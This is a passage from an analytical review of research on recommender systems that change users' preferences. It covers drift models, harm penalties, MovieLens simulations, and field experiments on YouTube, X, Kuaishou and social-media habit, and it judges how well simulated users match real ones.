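Chee and colleagues' third theorem shows that a platform can fail to find the best policy if it accounts for preference drift by alternating between two steps. The platform finds the best list for the user's current preferences, then works out how that list will change them. It repeats both steps with the new preferences until neither the list nor the preferences change.

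In the film example, the best choice at 0.2 is the thriller, which moves her to 1.09. At 1.09 the thriller is again the best choice, by a wider margin, so the procedure stops. It treats her preferences as fixed at each stage, so the harm penalty has no effect, even with λ at a million.

Moving gradually from one policy to the other doesn't work either. Suppose the recommender shows the comedy in some fraction of rounds, at random, and the thriller in the rest. For a user who starts at 0.2, steady-state harm is 0.19 with no comedies, 0.31 with a quarter and 0.44 with half. It is close to 0.5 when the fraction is just under 60%, then drops almost to zero just above 60%. Up to that point, the thrillers maintain her taste for violence, and in the rounds with a comedy she looks for something else. A platform that added comedies a few at a time would see harm rise at every step and would probably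 give up.

Chee and colleagues therefore propose algorithms that search directly for the policy that is best at the steady state. For each change to the list, the search has to account for both the immediate effect on what the user picks and the later effect of the preferences she ends up with. Depending on where it starts, a search that accepts only improvements could still get stuck at the thriller.

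### The film experiment

The experiment uses MovieLens ratings in five genres, with 100 users and 100 films in each. The initial preferences come from real data, and the drift is simulated.

Comparing the fixed-preference optimum with the drift-aware policy isolates the value of allowing for drift. The drift-aware policy reduced harm from 0.071 to 0.055 for Action films (23%) and from 0.054 to 0.037 for Sci-Fi (31%), or about 16 and 17 fewer harmful choices per thousand, respectively. These reductions were possible only because preferences changed, since no policy could have beaten the fixed-preference optimum if preferences had stayed fixed.

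Chee and colleagues also report a much larger improvement, 77%, but that is relative to random recommendation. It combines the benefit of allowing for drift with the benefit of knowing anything about what the user likes, and most of it could come from the latter.

The experiment shows that a drift-aware policy can also do better with real films and ratings, across many items and dimensions, so the reversal in the three-film example doesn't arise only because the items were chosen to produce it. But the size of the gain depends on the drift that Chee and colleagues assumed for the simulated users, and the data don't show whether MovieLens users would have changed in this way.

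Parental guidelines are also a rough label for harm, since they apply to every viewer alike. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, a later paper that Chee and Dean co-wrote, provides more specific labels. It matches 32,604 MovieLens films to 137 content warnings from a site where viewers vote on whether each warning applies, and it counts a warning as present if at least 75% of votes are yes. One user may want to avoid films in which an animal dies, while another may not mind. If the model used these warnings, each user would have her own set of harmful items, and a drift that protects one user could lead another towards films she wants to avoid. The datasets don't include preference drift, so researchers would still have to supply the update rule.

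### What the recommender has to know

The drift-aware policy needs α, β, c and the user's present and inherent preferences. In the three-film example, errors in any of these can matter.

Which film does less harm depends on the strength of attraction (α) relative to the anchor (β). When α is ten times β, the comedy does much less harm than the thriller. When α is a tenth of β, the user's preference barely moves and the thriller does less harm, 0.21 against 0.23, as it does with fixed preferences. The ranking changes when α is about a sixth of β, so the fixed-preference ranking can be wrong even when attraction is much weaker than the anchor. A stronger anchor also removes the trap at 1.5. When α and β are equal, the comedy draws every user's preference down to about −0.88.

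The weight of ignoring the list, c, matters just as much. If c is zero, the user always picks from the list and harm is zero under every policy. As c grows, the recommender has less influence over what she consumes. Above about 2.3, a user who starts at 0.2 drifts up instead of down when the comedy is recommended, because she ignores it too often and finds the harmful film too often. At c = 3, the steady-state harm is 0.36 with the thriller and 0.83 with the comedy, so the thriller is again less harmful, as it was with fixed preferences, but by a far larger margin.

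Chee and colleagues calibrate c for their experiment, which is sensible because so much depends on it. But a single value can't describe both users who take whatever the platform offers and users who arrive looking for something specific.

Wrongly judging the user's present preference to be below 0.59 does more harm than wrongly judging it to be above. If she is below 0.59 and the recommender shows the thriller, the harm is 0.19 when it could have been almost nothing. If she is above 0.59 and the recommender shows the comedy, the harm is 0.78 when it could have been 0.19. If the recommender estimates more than about a 24% chance that she is above 0.59, showing the thriller does less harm on average. It is hard for the recommender to be sure enough to show the comedy, because it infers her preference from clicks, which come partly from chance.

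### Other rules, other rankings

The reversal depends on attraction, so it is worth running the example with other kinds of drift.

With a pure return to baseline, α is zero and the steady state is u₀ under every list. A user who is at 1.5 today has a harm of 0.15 with the thriller and 0.78 with the comedy. As she returns to 0.2, these become 0.20 and 0.26, the same figures as for fixed preferences, and the thriller is still less harmful. A simulation can therefore include preference drift and still reach the fixed-preference verdict if the drift doesn't respond to what the user consumes.

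Satiation has the opposite effect to attraction, so consuming an item lowers the user's preference for it. Suppose repetition takes 0.5 off her score for whichever film the recommender keeps showing, and nothing else changes. Harm then settles at 0.30 with the thriller and 0.34 with the comedy. The ranking is the same as with fixed preferences, but a fixed-preference simulation would understate both figures because a bored user looks elsewhere. The recommender could reduce the harm by alternating between the two films, although this was a bad idea under attraction.

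Under biased assimilation, the comedy would be actively harmful to her. Her score for it is −0.4, so it pushes her away. With a sensitivity of 0.1, one comedy would raise her preference from 0.2 to 0.28, closer to the harmful film. (This leaves out the rescaling in Dean and Morgenstern's version, which in one dimension would erase everything but the sign.)

The advice to show her comedies thus holds under attraction, fails under a return to baseline or satiation, and backfires under biased assimilation. The psychological evidence doesn't establish which rule applies to a person choosing films.

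### Whether the steady state is unique

A policy has a definite long-run harm only if it leads to one steady state. Chee and colleagues' second theorem gives a sufficient condition for this, and they suggest that rescaling the vectors can always satisfy that condition. The rescaling shrinks every item vector by a factor τ and stretches the preference vectors by the same factor. Every score u·v stays the same, so the user appears unchanged.

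The condition involves the length of the inherent preference vector multiplied by the lengths of the item vectors. Rescaling does not change that product, so the condition can remain unmet however large τ is.

More seriously, rescaling changes the update. The user moves the same fraction α towards item vectors that are τ times shorter, while her preference vector is τ times longer, so the items' pull relative to her preferences is weaker by a factor of τ². To keep her behaviour the same, the modeller would have to multiply that pull by τ², which would undo the benefit of rescaling.

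Setting τ = 2 in the film example puts the thriller at 0.5, the comedy at −1 and the harmful film at 1, and makes her inherent preference 0.4. The starting scores are unchanged, as are the clicks and harm in the first round. But the comedy now has a single steady state, with clicks of 0.66 and harm of 0.05. The original version had two, one with almost no harm and one with harm of 0.78. A user who starts at the equivalent of 1.5 therefore no longer ends up in the high-harm state, even though the change looked like only a change of units.

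A large enough τ removes the extra steady states in this example by taking away most of the items' influence. As τ grows, the preference she ends up with approaches one eleventh of her inherent preference, whatever the recommender shows. A researcher who rescales to get a unique steady state is modeling a different user, and should defend that choice with evidence about how fast people change.

### Averages and individual users

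The steady states above describe how preferences move on average, but a real user picks one film at a time. With α = 0.5, a single pick can change her preferences a lot.

A user who starts at 0.2 and is recommended the comedy moves down to −0.05 on average. She has a 52% chance of picking the comedy and landing at −0.90, a 22% chance of finding the thriller and landing at 0.60, and a 26% chance of picking the harmful film and landing at 1.10. So after one round, nearly half of such users are above 0.59, the threshold that the average user never crosses.

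Users can also escape the trap at 1.5. A user there has about a 5% chance per round of picking the comedy, and one comedy takes her to about −0.3, after which she will probably keep moving down. At −1.80, the chance that she picks anything other than the comedy is about 1 in 7,000. With steps this large, most users who get only the comedy would eventually end up at the low steady state, wherever they began. The average model does not show the early harm to users who start low, and it overestimates how long users who start high will stay there.

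The average is a much better guide when steps are small. If α and β are both a hundred times smaller, the steady states are the same, but one comedy moves the user at 1.5 by less than 0.02, so she would escape only after an improbable run of comedies. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) also uses a deterministic system to capture the long-run behaviour of a random one. In its model, the number of steady states depends on how strongly the recommender exploits what it has learned about the user.

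### Harm on the way to the steady state

Smaller steps fix one problem but delay the steady state. In the original example, the comedy is more harmful than the thriller only in the first round, at 0.26 against 0.20. By the second round, the average user's harm is 0.15 with the comedy and 0.22 with the thriller. With steps a hundred times smaller, the comedy remains more harmful for nearly 40 rounds and its total harm stays higher for more than 70, so a platform that tested both policies for 30 rounds would pick the thriller.

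The better policy depends on how long users stay and how much early harm matters. If the harmful item is a violent film, a few extra viewings may be acceptable in exchange for a lasting change. If it is a video that encourages self-harm, a policy that raises exposure for the first 40 rounds is hard to justify by its steady state.

Experiments on real platforms also find that measuring harm at the end of a run and measuring total harm can give different results. In *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak ran automated accounts on YouTube for 30 rounds, with 1,000 accounts in each of 18 conditions. In some conditions, software on the user's side moved videos that a classifier judged harmful to the bottom of the list before the account chose one. In the queue of videos that YouTube shows next to the current one, this did not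 significantly affect how much the harmful share changed between the first and last rounds, but it reduced harmful recommendations over all 30 rounds. Among accounts whose training history was 25% harmful, the software lowered the harmful share from 1.06% to 0.80%.

Although the accounts' preferences are fixed, the result shows that a study reporting only the final state can miss an earlier reduction.

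### When the filter leaks

Li and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the assumption that the recommender never shows harmful items. When there was no intervention, their classifier judged 8.48% of the videos on the accounts' YouTube homepages harmful, compared with 0.93% in the queue. The classifier read only titles and descriptions, so it may have flagged some harmless videos. If it wrongly flagged even one harmless video in 20, more than half of the homepage figure would be false alarms. The low figure for the queue suggests that it made this mistake much less often, at least if the harmless videos on the homepages and in the queue are similar.

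Suppose the harmful film replaces the intended one in 8% of rounds. The thriller's steady-state harm rises from 0.19 to about 0.25. The comedy still works for a user who starts at 0.2, and her harm ends up at about 0.002, because by then she no longer wants the harmful film when she sees it. But the starting point that separates the two outcomes moves from 0.59 to about 0.48, so the leak leaves more users with the worse outcome. The leak also undermines the first theorem, because keeping the user on the list is not always safest once harmful items can appear there.

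Platforms sometimes show users content they have asked not to see. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) analysed a month of data from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Of the 7,601 users who had reported a video or asked for no more like it, about 8% were later shown a video they had already flagged. Flagged and unflagged videos also had similar distributions of watch time, with many videos skipped at once and another group watched to the end. De Toni and colleagues conclude that maximising engagement does not necessarily mean showing less harmful videos. In the model of Chee and colleagues, where preferences are fixed, maximising engagement does minimise harm. The results differ because Kuaishou's recommendations include unwanted videos.

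De Toni and colleagues propose removing videos that a user is likely to flag and replacing them with videos she has watched before without complaint. Their method guarantees that the expected share of unwanted videos stays below a chosen level. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the data used to set the filter and the data it is later applied to could be swapped without changing their joint distribution. Preference drift makes that assumption less plausible, because the user may flag different videos next year. Under attraction, the repeated videos would also strengthen the tastes they reflect, and De Toni and colleagues acknowledge that repetition could have unintended effects such as increased polarisation.

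Other models include harmful items among the recommendations from the start. Facebook (2021), describing work on preference amplification by Kalimeris and colleagues, asks when a recommender would respond to a drift in a user's preferences by showing her more harmful items. Chee and colleagues exclude that question by assuming perfect filtering. This gives them a cleaner result, but one that covers the less important half of the problem for a platform where much of the harm comes through the feed.

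Researchers who measure harm only in the feed have the opposite blind spot. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, cite Chee and colleagues for the point that fixed penalties on problematic content can fail when preferences evolve. Their own method, RankAid, re-ranks films for users at risk of suicide. It adjusts each film's predicted relevance by

− a × vulnerability × risk + b × vulnerability × therapeutic value,

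where a and b set the strength of the intervention and a language model supplies the risk and therapeutic value of each film. As they raised the user's vulnerability from 0 to 1, the share of harmful films in the top ten fell from 9.2% to zero. A standard measure of ranking accuracy fell from 0.220 to 0.150.

Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues set the user's vulnerability by hand, and it stays fixed whatever she sees. They call the loss of accuracy acceptable, but it is almost a third, and the user may be more likely to ignore a list that suits her less well. Their harm measure would not include what she did next. In the three-film example, it would give zero for both the thriller and the comedy, even for the user at 1.5 who picks the harmful film 78% of the time.

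### Overuse as the harm

If the harm is overuse, staying on the recommender's list can be the problem, though so far it has counted as success. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) models a user who can pursue a healthy goal, wait, or use social media. Short use can turn into prolonged use, with a 50% chance in one example, and prolonged use leads to a period of bad after-effects.

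Two systems in the user assign a value to each action. One is habit, which learns from past rewards. The other plans ahead using what the user has learned about consequences. The combined value is

Q = w·Q_planning + (1 − w)·Q_habit,

where w is the weight on planning. If habit gives opening the app a value of 1 and planning gives it −1, a user with w = 0.3 values it at 0.4 and opens it, while a user with w = 0.6 values it at −0.2. These values change with experience, and the recommender influences that experience, so what a user does late in the run depends on what the platform showed her earlier.

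Livella and colleagues measure harm as a pattern of behaviour. They divide each run of 100,000 steps into segments of 200 and classify each segment as healthy, addicted, balanced or uncertain. "Addicted" is not a clinical diagnosis but means that the user chooses short-term rewards too often compared with the best long-term policy. No single video has to be harmful, and the same video can appear in a balanced segment or an addicted one.

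Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations for each type of user. When the recommender was built only to maximise engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mainly became addicted, while those for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform. Balanced use was rare. The researchers then added a second module, which earns a reward when the user avoids content and loses one when she uses the platform for too long. This reduced addiction, but many users eventually left altogether. When both modules learned from every interaction, balanced use became more stable and addiction fell substantially in all the populations. Some addiction persisted under difficult conditions, and all the users were synthetic.

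The two harm measures can classify the same behaviour in opposite ways. In the film example, the best outcome is a user who accepts 97% of what the recommender offers. Chee and colleagues' model doesn't include session length or after-effects, so it can't show whether she is content or hooked. To tell which, Livella and colleagues would need to know what else she had stopped doing.

The papers also differ on what happens when a user stops following recommendations. In the work of Livella and colleagues, using the recommender less can be a way for the user to look after herself. The same is true in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, whose reactive users click less to protect their opinions. In Chee and colleagues' simulation, the user can be harmed only by ignoring the list, because she always picks something else from the same catalogue. A recommender that encourages people to leave would therefore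 look protective in the first kind of simulation and dangerous in the second, even with the same people and the same videos.

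## Estimating preference change from data and checking simulated users against real ones

The update rule and its step sizes can determine which of two recommenders does less harm, so researchers need to estimate them from real people's behaviour. Most available data are click logs, and very different preference changes can produce the same clicks.

Suppose politics accounts for 30% of a user's clicks in January and 60% in June. In January, politics also made up 30% of her list, and she liked political videos as much as any others. By June the recommender may have raised the share of politics on her list to 60%, and her clicks would then follow without any change in her preferences. Or the list may still be 30% politics, and she now likes political videos more. If w is the weight of a political video relative to any other video, politics gets a share of

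0.3w / (0.3w + 0.7)

of her clicks, which equals 60% when w is 3.5. In the logit model, her score for political videos would have risen by about 1.25, the natural logarithm of 3.5.

Mixtures of the two fit equally well, such as a list with 45% politics and a weight of 1.83. The odds that she clicks on politics are the weight w times the odds of politics on the list, and a click log contains only the product. A longer log would give a more precise estimate of the 60% but would not separate the two factors.

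### What lists, random exposure and surveys add

If the platform also recorded its lists, a researcher could calculate w. But w is an average over the political videos on the list, and the recommender chooses those too. Suppose the user has always given debates a weight of 3.5 and interviews with ministers a weight of 0.5. In January, one in six of the political videos on her list is a debate and the rest are interviews, so w is 1. By June, the recommender has learned that she prefers debates, and they are the only political videos it shows her. Politics still makes up 30% of the list, but w has risen to 3.5 although her preferences haven't changed.

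A test list avoids this problem. At both dates, the platform draws some videos at random, in the January proportions, and records which ones she picks. It can also choose a group of similar users at random, withhold political videos from them between the two dates, and give them the same test. Politics would then get these shares of clicks in June:

| What changed | Her usual list | Her test list | Test list of users without political recommendations |
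| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her list has more politics | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Her list has better-chosen political videos | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Recommendations made her like politics more | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Recommendations taught her that political videos are better than she thought | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| An election made everyone like politics more | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The test list separates a change in the user from a change in the recommender, and the comparison group separates induced drift from the effect of outside events. Neither method distinguishes a user who develops a new taste for politics from one who discovers that she already likes political videos. If a user expected political videos to bore her and finds them 1.25 points better than she expected, their weight rises by the same factor of 3.5 as if her taste had changed. Unless the user model stores expectations separately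 from tastes, both cases count as preference drift under the definition used here, though few people would object to a recommender that helps a user find out what she already likes.

Surveys can help distinguish learning from changing tastes. A researcher could ask a user to predict how much she will enjoy a political video and to rate it afterwards. If she is learning, her predictions will rise towards her ratings, which will stay the same. If her tastes are changing, her ratings will rise too. Her answers will also depend on the wording of the questions and on what she is willing to admit.

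Slow drift is hard to detect in one person by any of these methods. A rise from 30% to 60% would be clear from 100 clicks on test lists at each date, but detecting a rise from 30% to 35% with a four-in-five chance would take about 1,400 at each date. Few users would put up with that many random videos. Researchers therefore have to pool users, and an average can hide changes in opposite directions. Dean and Morgenstern prove that a user's initial preferences are recoverable, but this does not solve the problem because their proof assumes the update rule is known.

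### Models that track drift

Designers of recommenders have long tracked changing preferences because doing so improves predictions. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, let the parameters of a matrix-factorisation model of Netflix ratings vary over time. The average rating in those data jumped in early 2004. A model that allows for the jump predicts better, even though the jump probably doesn't reflect a change in preferences, since it is unlikely that so many people began to enjoy films more at the same moment.

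Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) assume that a user's preferences in each period depend on her preferences in the previous period and on outside factors, such as a pregnancy or a news event. Her preferences then determine her interactions, from which a neural network infers the outside factors. Wang and colleagues accept that past interactions can also influence preferences, but they leave this effect out of their causal diagram because it is hard to infer from interactions alone and, in their view, relatively weak. The diagram also omits the recommended list. The method predicted better than competing methods on three datasets, but it would attribute any preference drift in those data that recommendations caused to outside factors.

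*MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) gives drift an even larger role. It divides the histories of 99,355 Amazon customers into months and uses a small language model to summarise each month as a vector. It then combines the user's current state, direction of change and predicted next state. In tests that mixed the right product with 999 others, MEMOIR ranked it in the top ten 10.8% of the time, compared with 11.8% for UniSRec, the strongest competing model. MEMOIR was very slightly ahead on two measures that give more credit for a higher position.

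Tracking drift may not have produced these results. When Bae removed the division into months, the main ranking score fell by less than 2%, and removing the part that rewards a steady direction of change made almost no difference. MEMOIR's lead in ranking quality came from the users with the most drift and those with the least, while UniSRec did better for those in between. Bae leaves the explanation for this pattern as an open question.

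The measure of drift is also doubtful, because it can be high even when preferences haven't changed. Bae finds that a user's mix of product categories in one month differs from the next month's by an average of 0.795, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. But a shopper with fixed preferences who buys one item a month, chosen at random from ten equally likely categories, would average 0.9, because she would usually buy from a different category the next month.

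Social media produce far more data per person, but most of the data are hard to interpret. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, covers 200 users and more than a million events over 30 days. Almost 64% of the events are skips, and a skip may mean the user disliked the video or was only distracted. The benchmark therefore relies on repeated signals. An explicit action such as a like adds 1 point to a possible preference, and a weaker signal such as a long view adds half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, while a short-term intention needs only 3.

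These thresholds reduce noise, but they also favour whatever the platform shows most. A user who would love astronomy but sees only ten videos about it in a month cannot reach 50 points. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset also draws each synthetic user from the pooled histories of about ten people with similar interests. The benchmark can therefore test whether an assistant notices that a history has changed, but the change may not have happened to any one person.

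All of these models are built for prediction, and they can predict well without identifying the cause of a change. A model may correctly predict that someone who watched more politics in May will watch even more in June, whether the rise was due to an election, a new job or the recommender. The cause matters once the platform changes its policy, because a rise caused by the recommender may stop while one caused by the election continues. Forecasting preferences under a policy that nobody has used yet, as Carroll and co-authors try to do, therefore requires either further assumptions or an experiment.

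### When the recommender changes

Even an experiment can leave the cause in doubt, because the recommender keeps learning from the people in it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a week-long campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms in spring 2022. In the campaign's videos, 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised these videos' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users, and stopped for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

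The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the week and total use by 2.18%. The increase in total use faded after about six weeks, but eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher than in the control group.

Luo and colleagues explain this by what the recommender learned. It had been showing some users too little celebrity content to discover that they liked it, and the reminders gave it new evidence. To test this, they split what people played into two parts:

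share played = share recommended × conversion rate,

where the conversion rate is how readily users play what the platform recommends. Over the following eight weeks, the recommended share rose most for categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content before the campaign. The shifts were small. Games, the biggest gainer, went from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%. Conversion rates also rose in nearly every category, but the rises had no clear link to celebrity content.

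The identification problem also applies to the rise in conversion rates. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category, as in the example of the debates, but they say they cannot fully rule out that users also became more willing to watch. Live-streams, which the feed algorithm does not select, showed no effect, which is evidence against a general rise in attachment to the platform. Luo and colleagues also point out that celebrity recommendations increased most among users who had previously received a moderate amount of such content, about whom the system had the most to learn. This evidence is weaker because the differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance.

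Staying up late might also explain part of the result. If people watch more games and anime at night, a user who stays up later will have more of both in her overall feed even if the recommender has learned nothing. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would test this.

The experiment measured behaviour and the contents of the feed, not preferences. A simulation in which users' preferences stay fixed while the recommender learns could produce the same pattern, so an effect that outlasts its cause is not enough to establish preference drift.

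### When the user forms a habit

Better evidence that people themselves change comes from an experiment that left recommenders unaltered. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from that use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day lower in the next three weeks.

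To model this, Allcott and colleagues give each user a habit stock s, which grows with her use x:

s(t+1) = ρ(s(t) + x(t)).

The formula is the same as in the satiation model described earlier, but here a higher stock increases the desire for more instead of reducing enjoyment. The number ρ is the share of the habit that carries over from one three-week period to the next.

The experiment's figures allow a rough estimate of ρ. Suppose each minute of habit stock adds k minutes of daily use, and people do not plan ahead. The 56-minute cut then lowers the next period's stock by 56ρ and use by 56ρk, and the measured reduction in use was 19 minutes. In the period after that, the reduction should be 19(ρ + ρk), and the measured figure was 12. Solving the two equations gives a ρ of about 0.29 and a k of about 1.2, so about 70% of the habit disappears every three weeks unless further use renews it.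 A permanent change, such as an app becoming more tempting, would eventually have nearly twice its immediate effect. In the fuller model of Allcott and colleagues, removing self-control problems cuts use by 48 minutes a day once habits have adjusted, compared with 22 if habits did not form.

This gives a simulation of overuse a step size with some basis in an experiment on people, which most update rules lack. The step size applies to time spent on apps, however, not to a taste for any kind of content. The researchers' software recorded which app was open but not what was on the screen. The participants were also volunteers with Android phones in the first months of the pandemic.

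The data also cannot show that the whole effect came from changes in the participants themselves. After three weeks of lower use, the apps would have had less new information about them, so their feeds may have suited them less. Some participants may also have learned that they enjoyed the extra time offline. In surveys, those who received the bonus reported less mindless phone use and a smaller gap between their actual and ideal screen time, which is some evidence that they welcomed the change.

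### When attitudes move

Political experiments can test the opinion models more directly, because they measure attitudes with surveys. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people on gun control and the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, each person watched an assigned video and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four. Balanced lists had two videos from each side, while slanted lists had three from the side of the video just watched and one from the other. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

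The slanted lists raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Liu and colleagues knew what was on every list, so they could compare these figures with random picking, which would produce a difference of about 12 points. Someone picking at random has a 75% chance of choosing a video from the first video's side on the first list. That chance falls to 62.5%, 56% and 53% on the next three lists, because whenever the person picks a video from the other side, the next list slants that way. The average is 11.7 points above the 50% expected from balanced lists. The lists alone can therefore explain the change in viewing, with no change in preferences. However, people in every group watched their own side 4 to 5 points more than random picking would predict.

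On an attitude scale from 0 to 1, nearly all the differences between viewers shown slanted lists and those shown balanced lists were indistinguishable from zero. In one of the minimum-wage experiments, slanted lists made conservatives 0.03 points more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 points more conservative. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned whole sequences of videos, some increasingly extreme, and again found only minimal shifts.

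These results count against very fast drift but provide little evidence about slow drift. Suppose attitudes follow the attraction rule, with liberal videos at 0 and conservative ones at 1. If the step size γ is 0.1, as in most of the simulations by Curmei and colleagues, slanted lists would move someone who picks at random about 0.037 further than balanced lists. The three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so even drift this fast is near the limit of what they could detect. If γ is 0.01, the difference would be less than 0.005, which is far too small to detect. At that rate, watching 100 videos from one side would still replace 63% of the viewer's original attitude. Liu and colleagues also say they cannot rule out effects of long-term exposure, or effects on small groups of vulnerable people.

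A longer experiment on a real platform did find changes in attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one shifted an index of opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, it made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party allegiance and their feelings about the two parties did not change.

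Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest an explanation that doesn't require a permanent change of mind. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and some users began to follow conservative activists. They kept following these accounts after the algorithm was switched off, so the chronological feed continued to show them similar posts. A simulation that stores only the user's opinion and the recommender's estimates couldn't represent this lasting effect, because it doesn't record which accounts the user follows.

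The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than the evidence that switching the algorithm on had an effect. The algorithm's estimated effect on whether people considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable was 5.5 points among those who switched it on and 1 point among those who already had it. The 4.5-point gap is within its margin of error of about 5.4 points. The gap on Zelensky is 6.6 points, just outside its margin of 6.4. The two groups may also have differed from the start, since most people on the chronological feed had presumably chosen it over the default.

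Immediate reactions can also be a poor guide to lasting attitudes. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, researchers asked users how they felt about political groups after each post. Posts from an engagement-based timeline made them feel warmer towards their own side and colder towards the other than posts from a chronological timeline did. But when Guess and co-authors (2023) measured users' overall feelings of this kind, over weeks to months on Facebook and Instagram, they found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm. A researcher who fitted an update rule to the immediate reactions and let the changes accumulate would predict polarisation that the longer experiment did not find.

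The X experiment therefore provides the strongest evidence of a change in opinions, which are what opinion models simulate. A preference vector represents how much a person would like particular videos or posts, but none of the four experiments measured this for the same items before and after.

### Simulated choices against real histories

Researchers can also check a simulator by starting it from a real person's history and comparing the simulated choices with what the person did next. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera did this in two studies.

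*From Monolith to Mosaic* (2025) simulated 2,461 MovieLens users for 24 monthly rounds. It tested 14 choice models, including ones that pick the top two recommendations, pick two at random or favour higher-ranked films. Most simulations apply one choice model to everyone. With a standard recommender called ItemKNN, the model that fitted best on average was the best fit for only 25.8% of users. A "mosaic", which gives each user the choice model that fitted them best, usually came closer to the real mix of genres than a single model did.

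On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the mosaic's largest improvement over the best single model was only from 0.873 to 0.878. One reason may be that the measure leaves little room for improvement. The simulated and real profiles both include the same year of real ratings from before the simulation, which probably explains why even random picks from random recommendations scored 0.84. With so many models to choose from, some users' best fit will also be due to luck. Matching individual films was much harder. In the best case, the simulated picks included a film that the person rated positively that month in only 4.2% of months.

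The other Delft study, *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025), covers a much longer period. It used the listening histories of 1,262 people who were 12 to 25 years old in October 2011. It used six months of listening to set up the recommender and another six to fit a choice model to each person, then simulated four more years.

The choice model comes from research on memory. A genre's strength is the sum of t^(−d) over the user's past listens, where t is the number of hours since each listen. The higher d is, the more the model favours genres the user has heard recently over those she hears often. Suppose she played rock three times 100 hours ago and jazz once 10 hours ago. Rock leads by 0.75 to 0.50 when d is 0.3, but jazz leads by 0.16 to 0.08 when d is 0.8.

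The match between simulated and real genres got worse at every age. For 13-year-olds it fell from 0.684 in the first four weeks to 0.578 after a year and 0.497 by age 17. Alternative music fell from 17.1% to 12.9% of the new artists they actually listened to, but stayed at about 21% in the simulation. Real children also moved away from their early tastes faster than young adults did, a difference that was mostly absent from the simulation.

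Part of this decline may come from the measure. The 13-year-olds took up 13.9 new artists in the first four weeks but only 6.8 in a comparable period at 17, and a genre mix based on fewer artists varies more by chance. The sample also included only 42 of these listeners.

Ungruh and colleagues conclude that simulations based on past behaviour wrongly assume consistent preferences. But the preferences of their own simulated users were not entirely fixed. If simulated listens add to a genre's strength, as the design implies, then consumption strengthens a taste in the user model and time weakens it. On average, simulated users moved about as far from their early listening as real ones did. Their similarity to it averaged 0.646 with one recommender and 0.617 with another, compared with 0.632 for the real listeners. But the simulated users moved in the wrong direction, which a researcher who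 checked only the amount of drift would have missed.

### Treating a simulation as an experiment

Krauth and colleagues' RecLab paper tested whether a recommender's accuracy on old data predicts how well it performs once it interacts with users. It generally did, but further gains in accuracy brought smaller and smaller gains in performance, and the ranking of recommenders depended on how much data they started with. The users in these tests were simulated, so the paper compares two research methods without showing whether either matches results with real people.

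Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) argue in *Simulation as Experiment* that researchers should judge simulations by the standards of empirical experiments. They contend that simulation studies of recommenders differ so much in approach, and give so little detail about their methods, that their results are hard to interpret, generalise or replicate. To meet those standards, researchers studying preference drift would need to state in advance what the preference vector represents, repeat the simulation with other update rules, and report which rules reverse the conclusion.

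It would also mean testing the simulator on interventions, because a simulator can reproduce an ordinary history and still mispredict the effects of a different policy. The field experiments supply some targets for these tests. Simulated users who are paid to stay off their apps should cut back about as much as the real participants did, and return to their old habits as gradually. Simulated viewers of slanted lists should change what they watch but hardly change their attitudes. An update rule that fails these tests is wrong for those settings, but even a rule that passes could still mispredict how preferences change over a year, since none of these experiments followed people for that long.

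## Judging a recommender that changes the preferences it is judged by

Even if a simulator predicted perfectly how people's preferences change, researchers would still have to decide how to score the result. The usual score is engagement, which reflects how much the user likes each item when she gets it. A recommender can raise that score by finding things she likes or by changing her tastes until she likes what it has. Changing her tastes can raise the score more, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. The catalogue may hold more items that suit one taste than another, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

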